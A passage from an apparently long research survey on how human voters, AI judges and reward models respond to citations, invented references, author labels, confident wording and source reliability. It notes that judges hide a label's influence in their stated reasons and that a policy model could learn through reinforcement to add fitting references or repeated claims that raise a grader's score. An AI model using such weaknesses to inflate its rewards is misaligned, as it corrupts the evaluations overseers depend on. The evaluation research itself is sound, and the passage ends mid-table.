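On SciArena, a one-standard-deviation increase in the diversity difference raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points, while the same increase in the number of citations lowered it by 3.5 points. The diversity effect is barely significant, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.1 to 3.5. Age made no significant difference. In ResearchQA, people again favored diversity and fewer citations, and they also penalized mismatches.

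The negative effect of the number of citations seems to conflict with the small positive coefficient that Zhao and colleagues found in SciArena votes. One likely reason is that Hou and colleagues hold citation diversity constant. An answer with more citations but no more diversity mostly cites the same papers again, and readers may find the repetition tiresome without objecting to additional sources.

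### Where people and AI judges differ

Hou and colleagues gave the same pairs, in both orders, to four AI judges. Llama 3.3, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 are general open-weight models, and Skywork-Critic is a generative reward model. The table shows how many percentage points an answer's chance of winning changes when each feature increases by one standard deviation. Figures in parentheses are not statistically significant.

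| Who chose | Diversity, SciArena | Number, SciArena | Diversity, ResearchQA | Number, ResearchQA | Mismatches, ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | +1.8 | −3.5 | +11.7 | −6.5 | −10.1 |
| Llama 3.3 | +7.5 | −2.1 | +7.8 | (+0.7) | (+0.1) |
| Gemma 3 | +5.2 | (+1.4) | +8.8 | (+1.5) | (−2.3) |
| Qwen3 | +6.2 | (−0.4) | (+4.4) | (−0.7) | (+0.4) |
| Skywork-Critic | +7.0 | −12.8 | (+0.3) | (−2.3) | (+1.2) |

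All four judges favored diversity more than people did on SciArena, but in ResearchQA the estimated preference for diversity was largest for people. Skywork-Critic strongly disfavored citations on SciArena, an effect that was smaller and not significant in ResearchQA. The ResearchQA estimates are imprecise because they come from only 169 pairs, but developers still have reason to doubt that a judge's citation preferences on one dataset will carry over to another.

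People could open the cited sources and the AI judges could not, which may explain some of these differences. A person who finds that an answer's references don't support it might vote against it, even if it looks well sourced to an AI judge. But this doesn't explain the result for mismatches, such as a citation 7 with no entry in the reference list, because those are visible in the text of the answer, which the judges had. People penalized such answers by about 10 points, while no judge penalized them significantly.

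Measures of overall agreement don't reveal these differences. On SciArena, the best AI judge that Zhao and colleagues tested, OpenAI's o3, matched 65% of human votes. In ResearchQA, Yifei and colleagues found that a judge agreed with the annotators 71% of the time when asked only which answer was better. Adding scores from a question-specific rubric raised this to 74%, while people agreed with each other 84% of the time. A judge could reach any of these figures while giving no weight to whether the citations were sound.

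All the effects in the table are correlations, and Hou and colleagues say that their estimates are not causal. Diverse citations may go with some other quality that the regression does not measure, such as a better grasp of the subject. For the AI judges, they also ran an experiment in which they damaged the reference list of one answer in each ResearchQA pair and left the answer's text unchanged. In separate versions, they changed the publication years to future years, changed them to wrong past years, scrambled the words in the titles, or swapped the web addresses so that they no longer matched the titles.

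The first three changes lowered the judges' preference for the damaged answer by 6 to 20 points, so the judges were paying attention to the references. A careful checker would penalize future years more than wrong past years, because a paper from the future is obviously impossible, but every judge did the opposite. Perhaps the wrong past years made the references look out of date.

Swapping the web addresses caused a drop of only 2 to 4 points, and the effect was significant for just two judges. This may be the worst of the four kinds of damage for a reader who wants to check a claim, because the links lead to the wrong papers, but it barely changes how the list looks.

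### Choices and source quality

None of these features measures how reliable a source is. In the blood-pressure example, each of the four answers cites one source once, and the source says what the answer claims. All four therefore have the same citation count, diversity and support, whether they cite the registered trial or the seller. A regression on these features would not detect a preference for the trial even if every voter had one.

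The types of website that people prefer are only slightly more informative. Miroyan and colleagues sorted the cited sites into groups and controlled for the number of citations. Users tended to prefer answers that cited technology sites such as Stack Overflow (0.073), community sites and blogs (0.061), and social media (0.057). They tended to reject answers that cited Wikipedia (−0.071). After reading some of the rejected answers, the researchers suggest that Wikipedia articles are often too broad for the question or too old for news, so the results may not show a preference for less reliable sources. The groups also mix reliable and unreliable sources. The American news group contains both the Associated Press and Breitbart, a right-wing site.

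Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, used the same Search Arena votes to test whether source quality was related to users' choices. Yang matched the news sites cited in the answers with quality ratings from 0 to 1, which other researchers had compiled from fact-checkers and rating organizations, and counted sites above 0.5 as high-quality. In the 1,534 comparisons where both answers cited news and the user picked a winner, neither the quality of the news sites nor their political leaning was significantly related to the choice, but longer answers won more often.

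Yang takes this as a sign that users may not look closely at which sources an answer cites, but the test was weak. Depending on the company whose models wrote the answers, 90% to 96% of the rated news citations were to high-quality sites, so users seldom had a clear choice between a good outlet and a bad one. Even the number of citations, which matters in the full set of votes, had no significant effect in this smaller set. News made up only 9% of all citations, and the ratings apply to whole sites, not individual articles. The result is consistent with either indifference or a modest preference for better sources.

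A little evidence suggests that researchers care what kind of source an answer cites. Before relying on SciArena's voters, Zhao and colleagues asked four researchers to spend an hour with each of several research tools. The researchers considered papers more trustworthy than the blogs and media articles that ChatGPT and Perplexity sometimes cited. But these were four people's opinions of whole products, and they don't show how the researchers would vote on a well-written answer that cited a blog.

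A better dataset would record what raters thought of each source as well as which answer they chose. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues at OpenAI collected something like this for *WebGPT* (2021), in which they trained versions of GPT-3 to search the web and answer with quoted references. Paid contractors made about 21,500 comparisons between answers. OpenAI asked them to rate how trustworthy each answer's references were, mark how well each claim was supported, and only then choose an answer. Each comparison took about ten minutes. For most of the project, though, the contractors could skip everything except the final choice in 90% of cases.

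The reward model learned only from the final choices. The researchers tried training it to predict some of the other ratings too, but this did not make it significantly better at predicting choices. The choices could already have reflected a concern for reliability, because the contractors' instructions counted a claim as supported only if it was common knowledge or had a reliable reference, and listed unsupported information as the first thing to consider.

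It did not stop the finished system from sometimes quoting highly unreliable pages on questions designed around common misconceptions. One answer stated that the power of thought can make a wish come true. Nakano and colleagues suspect this happened because these questions differed from the ones in training. They also warn that their procedure encourages a model to pick references that raters will find convincing, even if those references misrepresent the evidence as a whole.

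## Experiments that add references, credentials or confident wording to an answer

An experiment can test whether references lead people to vote for an answer or merely tend to appear in better answers, which votes alone can't show. The researcher takes a finished answer, adds something that makes it look more authoritative or convincing without changing its claims, and has the grader judge it again. In the blood-pressure example, the researcher might add an invented textbook reference to the end of the plain seller answer. The reference provides no new information about the supplement, so a higher score would be a mistake.

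### Invented and irrelevant references

The main experiments with added references date from 2024 and tested models that developers have since replaced. In one of them, *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?*, Guiming Hardy Chen and colleagues found that fabricated references could mislead AI judges.

In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested 12 biases, including authority, with an automated framework called CALM. They took 150 pairs of answers from preference datasets covering areas such as code, truthfulness and role-play. A language model invented a plausible book, with an author, year and page number, and cited it in one answer of each pair. In the paper's example, an answer stating that 3.11 is greater than 3.8 gains a page reference to a nonexistent book on comparing decimals.

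Six AI judges compared each pair before and after the change. Ye and colleagues call the share of verdicts that stayed the same the robustness rate. They also had the judges repeat comparisons with nothing altered, because a judge's output is partly random, and they call the share of matching verdicts the consistency rate. Subtracting each rate from 100% gives the share of verdicts that changed:

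| Judge | Changed after an invented reference | Changed with nothing altered |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 33.8% | 9.4% |
| Qwen2 72B | 22.1% | 9.6% |
| GPT-4o | 21.3% | 7.5% |
| GLM-4 | 20.4% | 11.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 15.4% | 14.4% |
| Claude 3.5 | 13.5% | 8.5% |

ChatGPT changed its verdict more than three times as often when an invented reference was added as when nothing was altered. GPT-4 Turbo changed its verdict about equally often in both cases. The gap for Claude 3.5 is doubtful, since a share based on 150 pairs has a standard error of about three percentage points.

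These figures count every changed verdict, including any that went against the answer with the reference. The evidence that references helped an answer comes from case studies by Ye and colleagues, in which judges openly favored answers because of their citations. Web addresses changed verdicts less than books or quotations did. When the researchers prompted GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 to look for bias in the material, each identified the authority bias in 84% of cases.

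An appendix to *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) reports a seemingly opposite result. The researchers tested whether a developer could raise a model's score on Arena-Hard-Auto by adding many references to its answers. In this benchmark, an AI judge compares answers to 500 prompts. The researchers used answers from a small Llama 3 model, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

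In one version, they collected genuine papers, documentation and tutorials for 11 broad subjects, such as web development, and added the list for the relevant subject to the end of each answer. In the other, they took GPT-4's answers to the same prompts, found five to seven references related to each, and spread these through the small model's answer in a formal citation style. The score fell by 49% with the first method and by 48% with the second. The judge often called the references "unnecessary" and gave them as a reason for marking the answer down. (These are relative losses, so a score that fell from 10 to 5 would have lost 50%.)

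The two results are strictly compatible, because a judge that penalized every invented reference would also have a low robustness rate. But CALM's case studies suggest that references helped answers in its experiment, and they clearly hurt answers in Feuer and colleagues' experiment. The most likely reason is how well the references fitted the answers. CALM's invented book was tailored to the answer that cited it, whereas Feuer and colleagues added several references at a time, which suited a whole subject or a different answer. Their prompts were also mostly technical, and a list of papers beneath a piece of code looks like padding. Both judging prompts printed in their paper call for concise answers, so padding would lower an answer's score. The judges differed too, since Feuer and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini and CALM did not. An experiment would have to vary these things one at a time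 to show which of them matters.

If fit is the explanation, the judges in both studies were assessing whether a reference seemed to belong, which they could do without checking it. Feuer and colleagues conclude that references might still raise scores if someone adds them precisely enough. A policy model could learn to do this by trial and error in reinforcement learning.

Lower scores for added references don't show that the judge discounts unreliable sources, either, because the references in the first method were genuine and came from reputable places. In another experiment with the same judge, Feuer and colleagues made each answer wrong by changing one important fact, and the score fell by only 13%. That test used a different model's answers, so the comparison is rough, but GPT-4o-mini seems to have penalized surplus references more than a serious error.

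### Labels that name the author

A credential can also appear outside the answer, in a note telling the judge who wrote it. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) tested such notes on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, using 100 pairs of explanations people had written on Reddit and 100 pairs of short stories. After each pair, the prompt attributed each text to an expert in the field, a human, a language model or an unknown source. In other runs, it dated one text to 1950 and the other to 2025. The researchers assigned the labels regardless of who had written each text.

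Each pair went to the judge twice, with the labels swapped the second time. The verdict shift rate compares how often the judge picked the first text in the two runs. For labels $a$ and $b$,

$$\text{VSR} = P(\text{picks first} \mid \text{first is } a, \text{second is } b) - P(\text{picks first} \mid \text{first is } b, \text{second is } a)$$

For example, GPT-4o picked the first explanation 62% of the time when it was labeled "expert" and the other was labeled "unknown", and 44% of the time when the labels were swapped. The verdict shift rate is therefore 18 points in favor of "expert". Any preference for whichever text comes first affects both runs, so it largely cancels out.

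The paper describes the rate as the share of verdicts that flip, but the formula gives a net figure. If 25 verdicts in 100 flipped toward the expert label and 7 flipped away from it, the rate would also be 18. These are the shifts in percentage points:

| Preference | GPT-4o, explanations | Gemini, explanations | GPT-4o, stories | Gemini, stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert over unknown | 18 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
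| Human over unknown | 7 | 3 | 14 | 6 |
| Human over AI | 4 | 6 | 16 | 22 |
| AI over unknown | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 2025 over 1950 | 30 | 16 | 16 | 4 |

Marioriyad and colleagues conclude that judges rank authors in the order expert, human, AI, unknown. The lower part of that order appears in all four columns, but the evidence for it is thin, because a shift of four points is a net change of four verdicts. The shifts are also not very consistent in size. On stories, Gemini preferred "human" to "AI" by 22 points and "AI" to "unknown" by 5, yet it preferred "human" to "unknown" by only 6. The ranking of "expert" above "human" depends on one comparison with one judge, and the researchers never compared the two labels directly.

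The judges also had to give a short reason for each choice. They never explicitly mentioned the label, so the cue acknowledgment rate (the share of reasons that do) was zero. They cited qualities such as clarity and completeness instead, so a developer who read only the reasons would not have discovered that the label mattered.

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, extended the experiment to six judges and more labels. Their results on stories show how far judges can differ:

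| Judge | Human over AI | Reasons mentioning it | Educated over uneducated | Reasons mentioning it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 0% | 8 | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7 | 0% | 19 | 3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 45 | 1.5% | 35 | 6.5% |
| Qwen3 235B | 25 | 0% | 74 | 13% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25 | 0% | 65 | 1.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 11 | 0% | 46 | 5.5% |

No judge acknowledged the labels "human", "AI" or "unknown" more than 2% of the time on either kind of text. But on explanations, Gemma mentioned the author's education in 58% of its reasons and Qwen3 in 76%. They also mentioned the date in 46% and 57% of their reasons, respectively, and still preferred the newer text by 37 and 32 points.

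Mentioning a label also doesn't prove that it influenced the verdict. When judging explanations labelled with the author's ethnicity, Gemma referred to the label in 25% of its reasons and Qwen3 in 46%, but their verdict shift rates were 0 and −3. Gender labels produced only small shifts in inconsistent directions, and no judge mentioned them. Labels that suggest competence or recency had much larger effects, so the judges don't respond to just any label.

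In both studies, Marioriyad and colleagues treat every such effect as a fault because they hold that a judge should consider only the content. That is too strict for factual explanations, where a label can be legitimate evidence if the judge can't settle the question from the text. They did not establish which pairs the judges could have decided without the label, so some of the shifts on explanations may have been reasonable.

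The shifts on stories are harder to justify. A reader can judge a story from its text alone, so the author's education should make no difference. Yet across all the labels in the 2026 study, the average size of the shift was about 23 points for stories and 18 for explanations. One possible reason is that the judges had no firm standard for a good story, so the labels swayed them more easily.

The labels in these experiments also came from the judging prompt, which a policy model can't write. So the shifts in the tables don't measure how much a policy model would gain by putting credentials into its own answers.

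### Reasoning that sounds right

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and a developer can show that reasoning to the judge. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) tested how this affects the judge's verdicts in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*. Models answered 500 questions from each of four datasets, two factual and two mathematical. Ten judges then decided whether each answer was correct, once seeing only the answer and once seeing the reasoning too.

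Unlike an invented reference, a chain of reasoning can contain real evidence. It may reveal the error behind a wrong answer or supply a fact the judge lacked. A careful judge should therefore sometimes change its verdict, but it should not accept more wrong answers than it would without the reasoning.

Tu and colleagues report wrongly accepted answers as a share of all answers. Dividing by the share that were wrong gives the chance that a wrong answer got through. These are the results for four of the judges on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, with answers from a small model and a large one:

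| Judge | Qwen3 8B's answer alone | With its reasoning | DeepSeek-V3.1's answer alone | With its reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 50% | 86% | 23% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 17% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 18% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 12% | 63% |

With the small model's answers, the effect of seeing the reasoning depended on the judge. Qwen3 8B accepted far more wrong answers when it saw the reasoning, and the other judges that the researchers classed as weak also accepted more. In one case, weak judges accepted an answer that named the wrong woman as the girl in the video for Green Day's song "21 Guns". The reasoning began by placing the song on the wrong album, then gave a consistent story based on that mistake.

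The three strong judges accepted fewer wrong answers when they also saw the small model's reasoning, although the change for GPT-4o was slight. Part of the improvement came from rejecting more answers overall. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected 9% of the correct answers when it saw only the answer, and 44% when it also saw the reasoning. Reasoning that wavers or contains a visible mistake may have made the judge more likely to reject correct and incorrect answers alike.

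DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning misled every judge tested on it. When GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 saw only the answers, they were right about 88% and 90% of the time. When they also saw the reasoning, their accuracy fell to 52% and 56%, hardly better than guessing. Tu and colleagues suspect that the large model's reasoning looks plausible and well organized even when its answer is wrong, but they did not test this directly. The pattern is worrying for developers because the most capable of the four answering models produced the reasoning most likely to mislead a judge.

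A judge that accepts more answers after seeing the reasoning can look more skilled when most of the answers are correct. On a set of grade-school math problems, about 94% of the small model's answers were correct. After seeing the reasoning, Qwen3 8B accepted 99% of all the answers, which raised its accuracy as a judge from 75% to 95%. On 140 competition problems, half with correct answers and half with wrong ones, seeing the reasoning raised the share of wrong answers it accepted from 53% to 84%.

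To find out what the judges were responding to, Tu and colleagues inserted four true but irrelevant statements into the reasoning, such as "water freezes at 0 degrees Celsius". Placed at the start, the statements cut the share of answers that GPT-4o accepted from 49% to 18%, and the share that Qwen3 8B accepted from 91% to 61%. They usually lowered acceptance less when placed at the end. Making the statements false lowered acceptance further for most judges, but adding more false statements did not consistently lower it more.

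The researchers conclude that fluency itself persuades judges. But the experiment never made reasoning more fluent, so it supports only the narrower claim that judges penalize reasoning containing statements that are obviously out of place. A sudden remark about freezing water is a fair sign that something has gone wrong, but some of the penalties were still unreasonable. When the irrelevant statements came first, DeepSeek-V3.1 accepted just 1% of the answers, although 45% were correct, so it must have rejected nearly every correct answer because of them.

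The judges in this study had to answer at once, without reasoning first, and judges that can reason before answering might be harder to sway. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) found that AI judges also gave wrong mathematical solutions higher scores when deliberately persuasive language was added to otherwise identical answers.

### Confidence and jargon in reward models

All the graders so far were AI judges. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested scalar reward models instead. The researchers took pairs of answers from RewardBench, a benchmark that marks one answer in each pair as better, and added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to the end. The scores were random whole numbers, from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low. An instruction before the question explained the scale.

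When two copies of the same answer differed only in this confidence number, the reward models consistently preferred the copy with the higher number, for both the better and the worse answers. When the better answer had a low number and the worse answer had a high one, the models picked the worse answer much more often than they did without the numbers. Leng and colleagues found this preference in every reward model they tested, though its strength varied. The preference was weaker without the instruction about the scale.

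A high confidence rating may deserve some credit on a good answer, since being confident and right is informative, but rewarding it on a bad answer is a mistake. The Brier score gives a wrong answer a penalty of 0.81 if it is stated with 90% confidence and 0.01 if it is stated with 10% confidence, yet the reward models scored the more confident version higher. The experiment only concerns a number at the end of an answer, so ordinary confident wording, such as "clearly" or "studies prove", might have a different effect.

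In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested four reward models, all trained on the same preference data, and three AI judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) on reworded answers. They studied five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user and vagueness. For each feature, they used 100 questions and had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to have more of it. In the jargon example, a sentence about exercise and healthy blood pressure becomes one about "hemodynamic homeostasis".

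Rewriting can change an answer in unintended ways, such as making it smoother. The researchers therefore had GPT-4o rewrite the altered answer again to remove the feature, and compared the two rewrites. Three people also judged each pair, and the majority counted as the human choice.

Bharadwaj and colleagues report two measures. Skew is the share of pairs in which the grader prefers the version with more of the feature. Miscalibration is the share in which the grader disagrees with the human majority. Skew alone can miss disagreement, because a grader and a group of people could each prefer jargon in half the pairs and still disagree about every pair.

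The reward models' miscalibration was above 50% for both jargon and vagueness, so they predicted the majority's choice less accurately than a coin toss would. Their miscalibration was only about 15% for list formatting, because people liked lists too. The AI judges preferred the flattering version in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, while people preferred it in about half.

Jargon is the closest of the five features to a credential, because it makes an answer sound expert while leaving the claims roughly the same. A vaguer answer, by contrast, loses substance because it makes fewer specific claims. The human majority is also an imperfect standard. People may reject jargon because it is hard to read, which doesn't show that they would notice a false claim in plain English.

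The training data offers a partial explanation. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from the collection, when only one answer contained jargon, that answer was preferred 54.4% of the time. This slight preference may reflect how often knowledgeable answers use technical terms. The reward models seem to have greatly amplified it. Across the five features, the difference between two answers had an average correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's choices on the same rewritten pairs. Researchers have tried to remove such preferences by training the models further on altered answers.

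### Why a bonus for empty authority does not reveal a missing discount

Experiments that only add references to an answer can't show whether a grader discounts unreliable sources. Suppose a grader gives the plain seller answer a 5, and a 7 when an invented textbook reference is added. The grader might give a 7 for any reference, or it might still discount unreliable sources, giving a 9 to an answer that cites the registered trial and a 3 to one that cites an advertisement.

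The author labels come closer to testing for a discount, since "uneducated" suggests a less reliable author on factual questions. But the studies only compare "uneducated" with "educated" and report no results without labels. Qwen3's shift of 74 points on stories could therefore come from a bonus for the educated author, a penalty for the uneducated one, or both. To measure a discount, a study would need to attribute the same text to different sources and also test it with no source. Researchers have swapped sources this way mainly in the documents that models read as evidence.

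## Experiments that vary the source and the wording of evidence separately

Source swaps, which change only the stated source of the evidence, are the cleanest tests of discounting because wording can't explain a difference in the results. But researchers have mostly run them on models that answer questions, not on reward models or AI judges.

The results apply best to AI judges, which are often the same language models. Several of the experiments also ask a model to choose between two conflicting statements, which is close to choosing between two answers. A model that fails to discount claims from an unreliable source when a short prompt names that source is unlikely to do better when judging a long answer. Success in the experiments is weaker evidence of how a model will perform as a judge, because judges often see no source label and may also respond to tone, length and formatting. For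 scalar reward models, the experiments show at most what could have been inherited from the underlying language model.

### Source swaps on graders

No one seems to have published an experiment that changes only the cited source and compares a scalar reward model's scores. A simple version would replace "a registered trial" with "a seller's page" in an otherwise identical answer about the supplement. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) provides the nearest method, which relies on the same double rewriting that Bharadwaj and colleagues used to study jargon. But Reber and colleagues measured attributes such as sentiment, helpfulness and complexity, not sources.

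Researchers have tested AI judges by changing a text's stated source but not its wording. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models assess 4,800 statements on social, political and health topics. The models agreed closely when the prompt named no author, but much less when it attributed the statements to another language model or to a person of a stated nationality. The labels clearly influenced the judges, but nationality is not a measure of reliability, so the study can't show whether judges discount evidence from unreliable sources.

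*Labels, Sources and Routes* (Satla and Nagaraj, 2026) includes an unlabeled condition, which most such studies lack. Models rated the reliability of a proposed answer from 1 to 7 when the prompt attributed it to the model itself, to another assistant, or to no one. Across 40 model versions, the same answer scored 0.105 points higher when it was attributed to the model itself than when it was attributed to another assistant. Compared with no label, attribution to the model itself raised the rating by 0.058 points and attribution to another assistant lowered it by 0.047, although the decrease may be zero.

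In a separate task, all 34 model versions in the comparison corrected every wrong answer under both labels. So a label can change a score without changing whether a model catches an error. But these errors were evidently easy to catch, and the labels might matter more for errors that models sometimes miss.

### Identical facts from different sources

To isolate the effect of the source, Schuster and colleagues invented both the facts and the sources. They started with 373 fictional people, places, organizations and other entities, each described in a table, and changed one value at a time to make 7,440 conflicting pairs. In one pair, the tables describe a woman called Sarah Kim and differ only in her date of birth. One table is attributed to the "Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights" and the other to a social media user with a random name. No model could know the answer from training, and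 the tables don't differ in style.

Thirteen open-weight models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, chose between the two values. Models often favor a table because of its position, so the researchers compared each choice with the same model's choice when neither table had a source. Let $C$ be the prompt without sources and $C'$ the same prompt with a source on each table. The source preference is

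$$SP = P(A \mid C') - P(A \mid C)$$

where $P(A)$ is the probability that the model gives to table A's value, rescaled so that the two options add up to 1.

Suppose a model gives table A's date a probability of 0.60 when there are no sources, because that table comes first. With the registry on table A and the social media user on table B, the probability rises to 0.75, so the source preference is 0.15. If the tables trade places, the probability of the registry's date might rise from 0.40 without sources to 0.51 with them, a preference of 0.11. The average preference for the registry is 0.13, or 13 percentage points.

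All 13 models preferred a table with a source to one marked "No source available". Eleven preferred both governments and newspapers to private persons and social media users, and overall, governments ranked above newspapers. Models also favored newspapers with a higher circulation and accounts with more followers. The preference for higher circulation disappeared when the researchers presented the same figures as article numbers, so models were not just favoring large numbers. Academic titles, age and gender had only weak effects.

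It is sensible to trust a civil registry over an anonymous user on a date of birth, but the experiment can't show whether the models' preference is the right size, because an invented registry has no track record. Models also seemed too likely to choose a side. When the researchers added the option "Can't be answered", eight of the 13 models gave it a probability below 10% for unattributed tables, although nothing in those tables could settle the conflict.

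### When a weak source repeats itself

The preference for government sources was easy to overturn. Schuster and colleagues set one government table against social media in three ways and measured how far the source preference moved from its value without the extra support:

| Support for the social media value | Average change, in points |
|---|---|
| Two users, each with a separate copy of the table | 33.90 |
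| One user, with the table printed twice | 30.04 |
| Two users, both named above a single table | 6.17 |

In the first two cases, every model ended up preferring the social media value. In the third, models kept their preference for the government.

The models responded strongly to a second copy of the text and only slightly to the name of a second user. A Bayesian reader would instead ignore the reprinted table and give some weight to a second user who found the value independently. The models' behavior would be a serious weakness in a grader, because a policy model can easily repeat a claim.

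Adding an instruction to assess the credibility of the sources and ignore simple repetition reduced the effect, but in most cases it did not restore the original order of sources. The largest Llama model was an exception.

Fine-tuning worked better. The researchers kept a frozen copy of a small model, Gemma 3 4B, as a teacher, $f_t$, and trained a second copy, the student $f_s$. Each training example had an ordinary prompt $U$ and a version $R$ with one of the tables repeated. The training minimized

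$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\, D_{KL}\big(f_t(U) \,\|\, f_s(U)\big) + (1-\lambda)\, D_{KL}\big(f_t(U) \,\|\, f_s(R)\big)$$

with $\lambda = 0.2$. The divergence $D_{KL}$ measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The first term keeps the student's answers to ordinary prompts close to the teacher's. The second, with four times the weight, trains the student to answer the repeated version as the teacher answered the ordinary one.

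The training examples used newspapers and private individuals, and the tests used government sources and social media. The researchers also instructed the trained model to consider credibility. When a repeated table with no source conflicted with a government table, the effect of repetition fell from 45.9 points to 9.55. The model kept most of its ordinary preference for the government table, which fell from 29.6 points to 21.5. When the repeated table came from social media, the effect of repetition fell from 33.2 points to 7.2.

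This method preserves the teacher's ranking of sources, including any mistakes in it. It may also teach too broad a lesson, because the examples train the student to give a second copy no weight without showing it how to recognize a second, independent report, which should get some.

### Sources with a stated accuracy

To test whether a discount is the right size, an experiment has to state how reliable the source is. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026) did this with four-option multiple-choice questions. The prompt described a predictor that is right with probability $r$ and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random, then gave the predictor's answer.

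If option X is correct, the predictor names it with probability $r$. If another option is correct, it names X with probability $(1-r)/3$. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is the amount by which the log-odds of X should change:

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{3r}{1-r}$$

A predictor that is right 25% of the time on four-option questions is only guessing, so its answer should have no effect. If a predictor is right less often than that, its choice of an answer should count against that answer.

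Raising the predictor's stated accuracy from 5% to 95% should add 5.89 to the log-odds. It added 1.46 for the small model Qwen 3.5 2B and 0.40 for Gemma 4 E2B. Both models moved toward the predictor's answer even when the prompt gave its accuracy as 0%.

The researchers also tried less formal sources. The sentence "My dog thinks the answer is (X)" raised the log-odds of the suggested answer by at least 2 on average, enough to take a probability from 50% to 88%. Attributing the suggestion to a malicious actor trying to mislead the model still raised them by about 0.44 on average, enough to go from 50% to 61%. The models could lower an option's probability when a professor said it was not the answer, but they didn't do so when the only reason to was the source of the suggestion.

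Guo and colleagues suggest that training may cause this by rewarding models for following hints. They illustrated the idea with a very small model that received hints from an informative source and a worthless one. The model first learned to ignore the worthless source. They then rewarded it equally for choosing either source's suggested answer. Afterward it followed both sources, though it followed the informative one more often. The experiment doesn't establish that training had this effect on Qwen or Gemma.

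It shows why a source swap needs a condition with no source. Comparing only the trained model's responses to the two sources would show that it prefers the better one, which looks like discounting, but would hide the effect of the worthless one.

Other experiments with stated reliability also find partial discounting. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that models followed a source's false claims more often when its stated record of correct answers was better. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) gave models a rate stated by a reliable or an unreliable source, then showed them outcomes that contradicted it. A Bayesian reader would discount the unreliable statement from the start and abandon it sooner. Qwen3-32B did both to some extent. After sixteen outcomes, it had kept 0.45 of the unreliable rate and 0.83 of the reliable one. The smaller Qwen3-8B also abandoned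 the unreliable rate sooner but did not discount it at the start.

### Experts who endorse an answer

A credential is a less exact statement of reliability. In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) gave 11 models exam questions in algebra, law and medicine. After each question, they added a line saying that someone, such as a professor, thought a particular option was correct. The endorsers had four levels of expertise, and each supported the right answer in one version and a wrong answer in another.

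These are the percentage-point changes in accuracy on medical questions for an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which answered 54.3% correctly with no endorsement.

| Endorser | Endorsed the right answer | Endorsed a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| First-year medical student | −12.7 | −1.9 |
| Third-year medical student | −4.9 | −3.3 |
| Chief medical resident | +11.6 | −9.3 |
| Board-certified physician | +38.1 | −35.6 |

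The model followed endorsers more as their expertise increased. It also became less accurate when a first-year student endorsed the right answer, much like the people in Collins and colleagues' experiments who discounted unreliable sources too heavily. On these questions, two Gemma models also became less accurate when the student endorsed the right answer, and slightly more accurate when the student endorsed a wrong one.

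A model that can't answer a question itself should give a physician's opinion considerable weight, although Mammen and colleagues describe the preference for experts as a bias. If the physician is right in a share $p$ of cases, the endorsements change this model's accuracy by $38.1p - 35.6(1-p)$ points on average, which is a gain whenever the physician is right more than 48% of the time. Deferring is a mistake on questions the model could have answered confidently without help, but the averages don't separate those questions from the rest.

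The pattern also has exceptions. On the same medical questions, Qwen 2.5 14B gained 18 points when a first-year student endorsed a wrong answer. The extra line must therefore do more than change how much the model believes an option. It may also change how the model reads the prompt. The researchers took each model's probabilities for the answer letters without letting it write out any reasoning. Their finding that reasoning models are just as susceptible therefore applies to immediate answers, and might not hold when the models reason before answering.

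Mammen and colleagues then tried to remove the bias by steering, which means changing a model's internal activations while it runs. They wrote correct answers to about 90 questions in styles suited to each level of expertise, without naming any author. For each layer $l$ of the network, they calculated the difference between the average activations for the highest and lowest levels:

$$v_l = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_l^{\text{expert},\,i} - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_l^{\text{novice},\,i}$$

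Subtracting this vector, mostly in the middle layers, brought accuracy back toward its original level when a physician endorsed a wrong answer. Adding it made endorsements from people with little expertise more persuasive.

The vector came entirely from writing style, yet it changed how models responded to a stated credential. This suggests that the models represent expert-sounding prose and expert status in partly the same way. If so, a judge's response to a credential may be hard to separate from its response to the style that usually accompanies it. The researchers report a recovery only for wrong endorsements, and subtracting the vector would presumably lose some of the benefit of right ones.

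### Real and fabricated citations

*Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar, 2026) varied the truth of claims separately from the citations attached to them. The study used about 110,000 claims from datasets of general knowledge, science, medicine and law. Some claims were true and some false, and each came with a real citation, a fabricated one or none. Seven models responded to the claims, and an AI judge that had the correct answers marked whether each response contained an error. Human annotators checked the judge on a sample of 1,500 responses.

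Fabricated citations made every model less accurate on true claims, by between 3 and 22 percentage points. The effect on false claims varied:

| Model | Rise in errors on true claims | Errors on false claims |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.3 | Fewer |
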